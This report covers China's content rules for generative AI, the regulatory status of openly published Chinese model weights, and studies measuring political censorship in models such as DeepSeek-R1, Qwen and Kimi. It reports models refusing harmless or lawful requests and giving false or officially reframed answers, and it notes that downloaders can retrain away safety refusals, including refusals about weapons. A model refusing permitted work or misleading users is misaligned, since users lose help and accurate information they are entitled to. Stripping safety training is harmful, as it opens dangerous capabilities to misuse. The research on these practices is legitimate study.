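# Political censorship and state oversight of openly released Chinese AI models

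## Open weights, political content rules and the Chinese agencies involved

Chinese regulations require companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China to keep politically prohibited content out of them. A chatbot on a Chinese website will therefore either decline to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or give the government's account of them. Yet many of these companies also publish the underlying models as files that anyone in the world can download, alter and run on their own machines. Some users have made versions that answer the political questions the originals avoid. The Chinese government has let the releases continue, and state media celebrate them.

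Chinese open models are downloaded in large numbers, though the figures are uncertain. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives a government count of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. By July 2026, the state news agency Xinhua was quoting a Chinese share of 41% from Hugging Face data in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Meinhardt and colleagues point out that nobody has a full count of use, because a downloaded model can run on any sufficiently powerful computer without anyone else knowing.

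### Weights, training and refusal

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple, connected processing units. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the error. Each strength is a number called a weight. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The model consists of its weights and a modest amount of code to carry out the arithmetic. Whatever it has learned about chemistry, French grammar or Chinese history is stored in the weights.

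A model has "open weights" if its developer lets anyone download the numbers it learned in training. Chinese officials and newspapers usually call such models "open source", which implies that the training data and training code are public too, though most developers keep these private. Usage is shifting, and Moonshot now says "open weight".

Developers set the weights in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and the model learns to predict what comes next. Pretraining is the expensive stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but has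 not been trained as an assistant.

Post-training supplies that. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, or have it produce answers and then reward some and penalise others. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model made Chinese open weights famous, calls this stage "optimization training" in its public account of its methods. Its researchers write or generate question-and-answer pairs, a small portion of them possibly based on user inputs, and add specialised safety data meant to align the model with human values. The company also filters hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and other material out of the pretraining text, so a developer can shape a model's content at both stages.

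A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. Developers usually teach models to refuse during post-training, by training them on examples of requests paired with replies that decline them, until the model also declines similar requests that weren't in the examples. The same method can teach a model to decline both questions about making nerve gas and questions about Tiananmen.

The refusal is a tendency held in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too and can train it away. The *International AI Safety Report* lists several ways of doing this, including retraining the model on harmful examples and undoing the developer's earlier safety training. Both are cheap compared with the pretraining that made the model useful, which the original developer has already paid for.

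A derivative is a model made by altering or further training another model's published weights. Most derivatives have nothing to do with politics. Singapore's national AI programme built one on Alibaba's Qwen to handle Southeast Asian languages, and the Chinese screen maker BOE built one on domestic open models for its display factories. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models. A government that wants this kind of adoption has to accept that other people can alter the same weights to make a model discuss Xinjiang.

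### What changes with a download

Most people use AI models through a website or an app. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. In both cases the model runs on computers that the provider controls. The provider can require an account, keep logs, cut off a customer, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. It can also build the model into a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of ChatGPT, which is built around OpenAI's models. Such a system may include a filter that blocks certain questions before they reach the model or certain answers before they reach the user.

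The weights include none of that surrounding software. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) notes that the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights it publishes, and that the company has less control over how the weights are used after their release. A Chinese chatbot may therefore have two layers of political restriction, one trained into the model and one in the software around it. Someone who downloads the model gets only the trained layer, which further training can change.

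The legal terms also differ. According to the documentation for DeepSeek's V4 model (DeepSeek, 2026), API customers must accept the company's terms of service, while the weights are released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not require users, inside or outside China, to preserve the model's political answers.

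Publication is also permanent, because copies survive on private machines and other sites even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face takes a model down. The *International AI Safety Report* counts such removal as a real obstacle for casual users. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Users do not always need expensive hardware to exercise this freedom. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of equipment to run at full capacity, which puts them out of reach of a lone enthusiast. But companies also publish small models, and those with around a billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) can run on a phone. Alibaba's Qwen3 family starts at 0.6 billion parameters, and DeepSeek released smaller versions of R1 starting at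 1.5 billion. Other companies host the larger models and charge for access. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the software developer Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most at the same price as Moonshot. A user outside China can therefore rent a Chinese model from a company that has no obligations to a Chinese regulator.

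### Agencies and companies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads regulation of what AI services may show the public. Its aim is called "content security", but the Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety". An official who mentions AI *anquan* may mean a forbidden essay about the Communist Party, a cyberattack, or a system that escapes human control. This ambiguity causes much confusion about Chinese AI policy. Providers submit public generative AI services to the CAC before launch, a procedure known as filing.

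TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes the technical documents that turn broad legal duties into criteria an engineer can check, such as which categories of content a company should test for and how many test questions it should prepare. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports, and in October 2026 it proposed extending them to a list of AI technologies. MOFCOM is concerned with what leaves the country, while the CAC's content rules cover what people inside it see. Open weights involve both concerns because people inside and outside China can download the same files.

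The roles of regulating and promoting AI overlap among these agencies. The People's Daily article that praises open models also quotes Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, on AI usage as an indicator of industrial progress.

Four companies matter most here. Their motives differ, and so does their dependence on open release.

- DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also financed it. It concentrates on a small number of flagship models and, as of late 2025, had no large cloud business of its own.
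- Alibaba develops the Qwen models through its cloud subsidiary, China's leading cloud provider. Free models can bring it paying customers for computing, but it also has the infrastructure to keep a model to itself. In 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then went back to publishing its top weights with Qwen 3.8. Webster thinks the reason for the closure was most likely commercial.
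- Moonshot AI, a startup with Alibaba and Tencent among its investors, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai in English, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its backers include state entities as well as large technology companies.

### From the 2023 rules to Kimi K3

When Chinese regulators wrote the rules, the typical case was a chatbot running on a company's own servers. The open-weight models that fit awkwardly under those rules came later.

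- July 2023: the CAC and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect that August and extended China's political content rules to the output of public AI services.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, with its weights under the MIT licence. Its V3 model, a month earlier, had come with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. R1 dropped them.
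- February 2025: uncensored derivatives of R1 were in circulation within weeks, the best known being R1 1776 from the American search company Perplexity.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek released V4, again under the MIT licence. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), an August version superseded this preview on the same terms.
- 16 June 2026: Zhipu's GLM-5.2 appeared on Hugging Face. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) lists it too under the MIT licence, and Zhipu's own *GLM-5* repository gives its size as 744 billion parameters.
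- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and on 27 July it published the weights. The licence is Moonshot's own and stricter than MIT. A business that sells access to hosted models, and whose group revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

In November Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

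Over these eighteen months, the models that anyone can download and retrain also became much stronger, and they are no longer far behind those the leading laboratories sell. R1 drew users because it was cheap, free to adapt and good enough. Xinhua reported that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world at its release, behind one closed model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Webster wrote in August 2026 that the consensus in Silicon Valley put the best open Chinese models roughly six months behind the best American ones. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, GLM-5.2 had already led some analysts to doubt that the gap was so wide.

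### Two questions

The Chinese government polices political speech, yet it allows companies to publish models whose political limits anyone with some skill can remove. Webster argues that the government could certainly stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and concludes that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is a reasonable reading of eighteen months of inaction, but officials may also not have made up their minds. Webster himself thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control.

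He also questions whether the tolerance is puzzling. It is puzzling only to someone who expected Beijing to act otherwise, and the theory behind that expectation may be wrong. Perhaps outsiders assumed that the censors target any forbidden sentence anywhere, when they are concerned with sentences that reach a large Chinese audience. Readers can check this against the content rules themselves.

Beijing's tolerance of uncensored models may not predict how it will treat models that could help someone cause mass harm with a pathogen, a chemical weapon or a large cyberattack. The two cases are technically similar, because a user with the access to train away a refusal about Tiananmen can also train away a refusal about nerve gas. The government has watched the first happen for almost two years and is almost certainly aware of the second. But the cases may differ greatly in political terms. A dissident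 with an uncensored model still has to reach other citizens over platforms that check identities and monitor posts, while someone who wants help with a pathogen needs no audience and could be in any country.

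## What Chinese content rules require and whom they bind

China's political content rules for AI apply mainly to companies that run services. The central text is the interim measures of July 2023, available in English as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A company that runs a chatbot for the Chinese public has many duties under the Measures. A company that only publishes model weights probably has none, though a regulator could argue otherwise from the wording.

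### Services to the public

Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. The Measures therefore do not cover a bank whose staff draft memos with an internal chatbot, or a laboratory that trains a model but does not release it.

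The regulators narrowed the scope on purpose. Article 2 of their April 2023 draft began with the words "research and develop", and the final version drops them, as shown in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Han Kun. In *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the same firm, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) credit public comments on the draft for the change and think it greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model.

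Article 4 contains the political prohibitions. Services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of public virtues. They must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same sentence bans the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". The article does not name any events or people, such as Tiananmen, or define harm to the nation's image, so each company has to guess what an official would consider a violation.

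Other articles turn these prohibitions into work for the provider:

- Under Article 7, a provider must train on data and foundation models from lawful sources and take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.
- Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. It cannot treat an answer as the user's own speech.
- If the provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 obliges it to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, and keep records of what they did.
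- Article 19 lets inspectors ask where the training data came from, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In a guide for companies deploying DeepSeek in early 2025, Li Jiaying and Xu Rongyuan, lawyers at the firm Guantao, quote the older regulation that defines this phrase. The definition covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, livestreams, mini-programs and any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or could move people to a particular activity. Few public chatbots would fall outside such a broad definition. But the requirement still depends on a service's potential influence on a Chinese audience, which fits the view that the censors care more about reach than about forbidden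 sentences themselves.

Violations of the Measures are mostly punished under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 allows warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the fault, followed by suspension of the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For services that reach China from abroad, Article 20 has the CAC notify other agencies, which can use technical measures against them. In practice, this means blocking access from China, including to foreign websites that offer Chinese users an uncensored model.

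Filing has become routine. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the number of filed services at 748 at the end of 2025. Ten months later it was 1,245, according to a notice from 国家网信办 (the CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

### How a model passes or fails

The Measures do not specify how a company should show that its model is safe. TC260 provided a method in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document has no legal force of its own, but Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary from the time of its release, places it among the texts that companies follow because the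 regulator backs them. TC260-003 was also the only official document to give any detail on the assessments that Article 17 requires.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps most of the method. The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud subsidiary are listed among its drafters, so two of the main publishers of open weights helped write the test for political content. CSET, in the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), questions how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts in an industry where companies compete so hard and replace models so quickly.

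Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight concern the Core Socialist Values and repeat the prohibitions of Article 4 almost word for word. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter for sensitive uses such as medical services.

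The company writes its own test questions. The bank for generated content needs at least 2,000, with 50 or more for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups and 20 or more for each of the others. It needs two further banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The company must update the questions at least once a month. The thresholds in the 2025 standard are:

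| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model with the following results would pass on the smallest samples allowed. Reviewers find prohibited content in 70 of 1,000 answers (93% are clean), and the software finds it in 60 of a separate 1,000. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%) and 12 of the 300 it should answer (4%).

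The developer, concerned about the 12 sensitive questions that the model answered, then trains it to be more careful. In the next round, only 10 answers in 1,000 contain anything prohibited, and the model refuses 299 of the 300 sensitive questions. But it also refuses 24 ordinary questions about Chinese history and ethnic customs, or 8%, so it fails despite being more heavily censored than the previous version. A model can also fail by refusing too few sensitive questions, since it must refuse at least 285 of the 300 to pass.

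The question bank subject to the 5% limit must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. A developer therefore can't pass by training a model to refuse all political questions. The model has to discuss the Chinese political system without harming the nation's image, which gives developers a reason to train it to answer in an approved way as well as to refuse.

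Both documents define "model-generated content" as the model's original output, before any other processing, so a company cannot meet the requirement by testing an uncensored model's answers after a keyword filter has screened them. At least nine answers in ten must be acceptable as they leave the model, so much of the restriction has to be in the weights, which are what people download. Providers must also run filters in the service itself, checking what users type with keyword lists or classifiers (models that sort text into categories), and must suspend users who keep entering prohibited material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company set and announce its own limit.

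The rules also cover training data. If more than 5% of a sample from a source is "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. It must filter all the data it collects. People then check at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and software checks at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Under TC260-003, a company can assess itself or hire someone to do it, and it writes both the questions and the rules for judging the answers. Two companies with the same score may therefore have taken tests of quite different difficulty. A company that falls short on a provision can explain why and describe how it plans to comply. Senior managers, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report, so someone is answerable for it.

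Neither document has a comparable test for catastrophic misuse. TC260-003 included a passage directing providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives humans, copies itself, or is used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass mark for these risks. The 2025 standard omits the passage. A question about making a pathogen could still fall under danger to national security, one of the 31 risks, but a company could fill its question bank without including such a question.

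### Deploying someone else's weights

Many Chinese companies offer AI services built on models they did not train. TC260-003 required these providers to use a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks) that had been through filing. When the rule appeared, it most obviously hurt Chinese startups that had built products on Llama 2, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. Geopolitechs called the rule "a big deal" if the authorities enforced it, and said it might be a sign that Beijing wanted China to have its own model.

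The clause is missing from the 2025 standard, but the CAC has kept the distinction in its procedures. An application that directly calls a filed model's capabilities, through an API "or other means", needs only registration with the local internet office, a lighter process than filing. By the end of October 2026 there were 955 such registrations, more than double the 435 MLex reports for the end of 2025. The application must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

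A company's obligations when it downloads open weights depend on how it uses them. If only its own staff use the model, it currently doesn't have to register or file, according to Li and Xu. If it offers the public an application built on a filed model, it has to register. If the model has not been filed, the company has to take the service through the full filing process itself.

The CAC's notice does not settle whether a company that downloads the weights of a filed model, trains them further and offers the result to the public is still using the filed model directly or is offering a new one. The answer may depend on how much the model has changed. The question hardly matters for an uncensored derivative, because its makers removed the refusals that the test measures. A Chinese company that filed such a model could expect it to fail the test unless the company first restored the censorship.

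Enforcement has also targeted services, including at least one that ran on another company's model. Li and Xu describe three cases from the first half of 2024 in Chongqing, a city in south-western China. The local internet regulator summoned the operators of two websites that offered generative AI without assessment or filing, and ordered them to stop. It also ordered a small studio to shut down a service that gave users access to ChatGPT.

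### Whether publishing weights is a service

As the Measures are written, uploading model weights does not by itself count as providing a service. Article 22 defines generative AI technology as "models and relevant technologies", and a provider as someone who uses that technology to provide generative AI services, so the duties fall on whoever operates the model for the public. Those duties would also make little sense for someone who only publishes weights. A provider must sign agreements with its registered users and be able to stop the model from generating certain content, and a publisher can do neither once a stranger has downloaded a copy.

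DeepSeek and the other large developers both run services and release model weights. Article 22 counts access through an API as a service, so DeepSeek is a provider when it runs its app and API for users in China, and has to meet the content rules there. The Measures do not mention publishing weights, as DeepSeek does when it puts the same models on Hugging Face.

A regulator could use two texts against this reading. One is the definition of a provider, which covers services offered through programmable interfaces "and other means". An official might say that a public download is one of those other means. This seems a stretch, because it would put every open release in breach on the day it appeared and is hard to reconcile with the decision to take research and development out of Article 2.

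The other text is China's separate rules on "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for technology that generates or alters media. Li and Xu treat generative AI services as covered by these rules. Article 19 requires service providers to make a filing if their services can shape public opinion, and extends that duty to their "technical supporters". A developer whose weights run inside somebody else's Chinese chatbot could plausibly be called a technical supporter, though that is harder to argue if the developer has never heard of the service. Even if the clause does apply, it requires only a filing, which a developer with a public chatbot in China has to make anyway. It would not oblige the developer to keep the weights private or to control what other people do with them.

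Li and Xu summarise a related copyright case from a Hangzhou court. A company had built an image-generation platform on the open model Stable Diffusion, and its users produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court held that the company had helped others infringe copyright by failing to take reasonable care, but had not infringed directly. It reasoned that such a platform both produces content and manages other people's content. The claim was against the business that had turned open weights into a product, so the judgment doesn't settle whether the model's developer would have been liable.

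The part of the 2025 standard that covers models running on a user's own device comes closest to regulating models outside the provider's control. Users must activate such a service through official channels. The device must check the model's output against a keyword list and keep safety logs, and the provider must push updates to the device whenever it is online. Three of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on phones in this way. Chinese regulators thus regulate models on users' hardware through a company that ships a product and stays connected to it.

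The better reading is that the content rules bind whoever runs a public service in China and do not cover the publication of weights. But the rules do not expressly permit publication either. They simply do not mention publishers, which protects them less than an exemption would, because the CAC could write a new rule restricting them without contradicting an existing one.

### Draft exemptions and recent changes

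Some Chinese legal scholars have proposed writing the protection into law. In April 2024, a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, published version 2.0 of its *Model AI Law*, an expert proposal with no legal force. It would reduce or waive the liability of people who release AI free and as open source, if they could show that their safety governance met national standards.

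The proposal would put duties on those who develop AI as well as those who provide it as a service, but would exempt some developers on conditions. Under the 2023 Measures, a laboratory that publishes weights and runs no public service has no conditions to meet, whereas under the proposal it would have to be able to prove its good governance to be exempt.

China still has no general AI law, but it has amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not mention open source or the publication of weights. The amendment also raised fines, which affects AI providers because the Measures rely on this law for their penalties. The Measures remain in force under their interim title, and in its notice of 20 November 2026 the CAC cited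 them as the basis for filing.

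## How political censorship enters a model and how it is measured

A company that has to keep its chatbot within China's content rules can do so through the choice of training data, post-training, and the software around the model. Only the first two shape the weights that people download. Researchers have tried to measure how much political censorship Chinese models contain and where it comes from. Their figures for DeepSeek's models alone range from under 1% to nearly 100%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

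### Three points of control

The training data limits what a model can know. Pan and Xu point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026) that decades of online censorship have left little about protests in the Chinese text that models learn from. That text still includes official statements. A model that has read little about an event will describe it badly, even if nobody has taught it to refuse. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a censor, a developer's filter or chance caused the gap.

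Post-training can teach a model to recite the government's position as well as to refuse, however much it has read about Tiananmen.

A service-side filter works outside the model's weights. In tests for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025), DeepSeek's API blocked four sensitive topics with the error message "Content Exists Risk". In manual tests by Pan and Xu, Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to certain prompts by telling the user to change the subject and then erasing the conversation.

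Chinese regulators have pushed companies to change both their training data and their filters. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which credits the developer BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and setting strict standards for collecting web pages. According to the report, other companies, including 360, improved the software that blocks politically sensitive content.

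How often a model refuses political prompts can depend heavily on the filter, as with Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested the open-weight model on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts and found only 13 clear refusals. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website, so downloading it removed most of its clear refusals without any retraining. DeepSeek-R1 censored all 10,030 prompts, and its censorship remained in the downloaded model.

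### Refusals and altered answers

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard from soft censorship. Hard censorship is an open refusal, an error message or a canned denial. Soft censorship is an answer that omits or plays down something important. The term also fits answers that recast the sensitive part in official language.

Questions about Liu Xiaobo have produced both a refusal and a false answer. Liu, who had called for an end to one-party rule, won the Nobel Peace Prize after the Chinese government imprisoned him. When Noels and colleagues asked DeepSeek's V2.5 model about him, it replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." A Chinese model in Pan and Xu's tests answered that Liu was a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. The prompt, listed in Pan and Xu's supplement, had introduced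 him as a Nobel Peace Prize winner. Users can see from a refusal that something is missing, but they may believe a false answer.

Researchers disagree about whether to count such inventions as censorship. Pan and Xu do, because a false answer makes the truth harder to find, though they accept that models also make things up when they know little. Noels and colleagues leave them out because they think a provider is unlikely to steer its model into inventing facts. Another answer that Pan and Xu received is more clearly censorship. When asked about internet censorship in China, the model said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

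The form of a refusal can be a clue to its source. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and identical stock replies to filters, and refusals in varied wording to training. Stock replies are an unreliable sign of filtering for DeepSeek, however, because R1's weights alone can produce a stock apology.

### What DeepSeek-R1's weights contain

Naseh and colleagues built their dataset from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent media organisation. They derived 96 categories of sensitive topics from these articles, gathered questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more. They discarded any question that GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini-high or Meta's Llama-3-8B flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 English prompts.

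The dataset was designed to include only prompts that R1 censored, so it shows how R1 censors but not how often. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused openly in the other 2.7%. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. In both kinds of response, R1 skipped the step-by-step reasoning it normally writes out before answering. Gaps in the training data would not easily explain this, so DeepSeek probably trained the model on questions of this kind.

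For a fairer measure, the team had another OpenAI model write 30 new questions for each category, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question in 66 of the 96 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's economic campaign that ended in famine. R1 mainly censored direct questions, and showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate the deleted articles.

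R1's smaller versions inherited almost none of this. DeepSeek made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It trained six existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. On the 10,030 prompts, these models refused or gave stock answers between 0.15% and 0.30% of the time.

Distillation can transfer censorship with very few examples, as Naseh and colleagues showed in a separate experiment. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning examples and added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers added, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), while its scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same. When the researchers rewrote the censored answers as identical refusals, ten were enough to produce a rate of 98.5%. The model also censored responses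 on other Chinese topics that the added answers did not cover.

DeepSeek's own 800,000 samples therefore probably contained very few censored answers. The small versions of R1 that people downloaded rarely refused to answer or recited the official line, at least in English. The researchers did not test these models for subtler changes in framing.

### Which requests models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, through APIs. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, an early model from the group behind Zhipu, 10%. The five comparison models, from OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 2 families, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models refused questions about democracy movements such as Tiananmen most often, and they also refused many about ethnic issues and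 protests. They seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies, which have well-known official answers.

Models can reject even harmless requests. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changed one feature of a request at a time to see what triggers a refusal. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and varied only the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86.1% of the English requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, provided a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese,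 it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (60%) than requests that only expressed a view (33%). They refused requests to organise support for the government (54%) more often than requests to criticise it without organising anyone (42%). Research on Chinese social media has found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could bring people together. That fits the idea that Beijing worries most about speech that moves a large audience. But the 42% refusal rate for criticism alone is well above what that idea predicts.

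The models could tell the two kinds of request apart. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four labelled criticism correctly about 95% of the time. The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify some items. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be making their models refuse too much as a precaution, because a forbidden answer could harm developers more than an unnecessary refusal.

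### Answers that reframe

Soft censorship is harder to count, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would have contained. Noels and colleagues used agreement among models as the standard. They asked 14 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, which gave 156,486 answers. If 80% of the models mentioned something about a person, such as a crime they were accused of, the study counted its absence from another model's answer as soft censorship. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such information. The evidence is thin, because in English enough models mentioned a crime for only 9 of 57 figures born in China. Most of the models were also Western, which may exaggerate the omissions of the others.

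Qiu and colleagues measured censorship in R1 by comparing its reasoning with its final answers. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. For 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. None of the 20 neutral topics produced this result.

The researchers also fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek's V3 model and compared the two models' answers. V3's answers often included words such as "transparency" and "objective" that did not appear in R1's. R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, and both words are common in the party newspaper. Some of this may be a difference in style, and V3 has its own political restrictions.

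In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the published weights of nine models that answer questions about pictures, seven of them Chinese. They used prompts in Chinese and English and 200 images on sensitive subjects. Other AI models judged the 21,708 answers. The Chinese models advanced the government's account in 12.9% of their answers, and the other two did so in 4.0%. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue, near Tiananmen Square, as a military parade.

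Four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models changed markedly:

| Model | Open refusals | Answers with official framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Qwen's refusals fell by about half while official framing rose almost sevenfold, so counting only refusals would wrongly suggest that censorship had declined. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but less than 5% of the reframed answers. The cap on refusals in Chinese standards may have encouraged this shift, but the four models differ in size and design, so Yang and colleagues can't attribute it to a decision by Alibaba. The absolute rates are probably too low, because the AI judges caught fewer than half of the cases that human experts identified.

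### Why the rates differ

The results for DeepSeek's models show how much the method matters.

| Study | Model and access | Prompts | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | R1, open weights | 2,880 direct questions in English | Stock answers and refusals | Over 90% in 86 of 96 categories |
| Naseh and colleagues | V3, hosted by Microsoft | The 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored | Stock answers and refusals | 13.4% |
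| Naseh and colleagues | Small distilled versions of R1, open weights | The same 10,030 prompts | Stock answers and refusals | 0.15–0.30% |
| Pan and Xu | DeepSeek, through an API | 145 requests for information in Chinese | Short replies with refusal phrases | About 36% |
| Qiu and colleagues | R1, through DeepSeek's API | 646 requests for comment in Chinese | Errors and blank replies | 1.9% |
| Qiu and colleagues | The same | The same | Answers that dropped every word of the topic | 11.1% |

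Different definitions of censorship better explain why Qiu and colleagues report lower rates than Naseh and colleagues do in *R1dacted*. If R1 answers a question about Taiwan by reciting that Taiwan belongs to China, Naseh and colleagues count the answer as censored, but it passes Qiu and colleagues' keyword test because it contains the word "Taiwan". Qiu and colleagues mistakenly suggest that their rates are lower because Naseh and colleagues tested distilled models. The high rates in *R1dacted* came from the full R1, and the distilled models showed almost no censorship.

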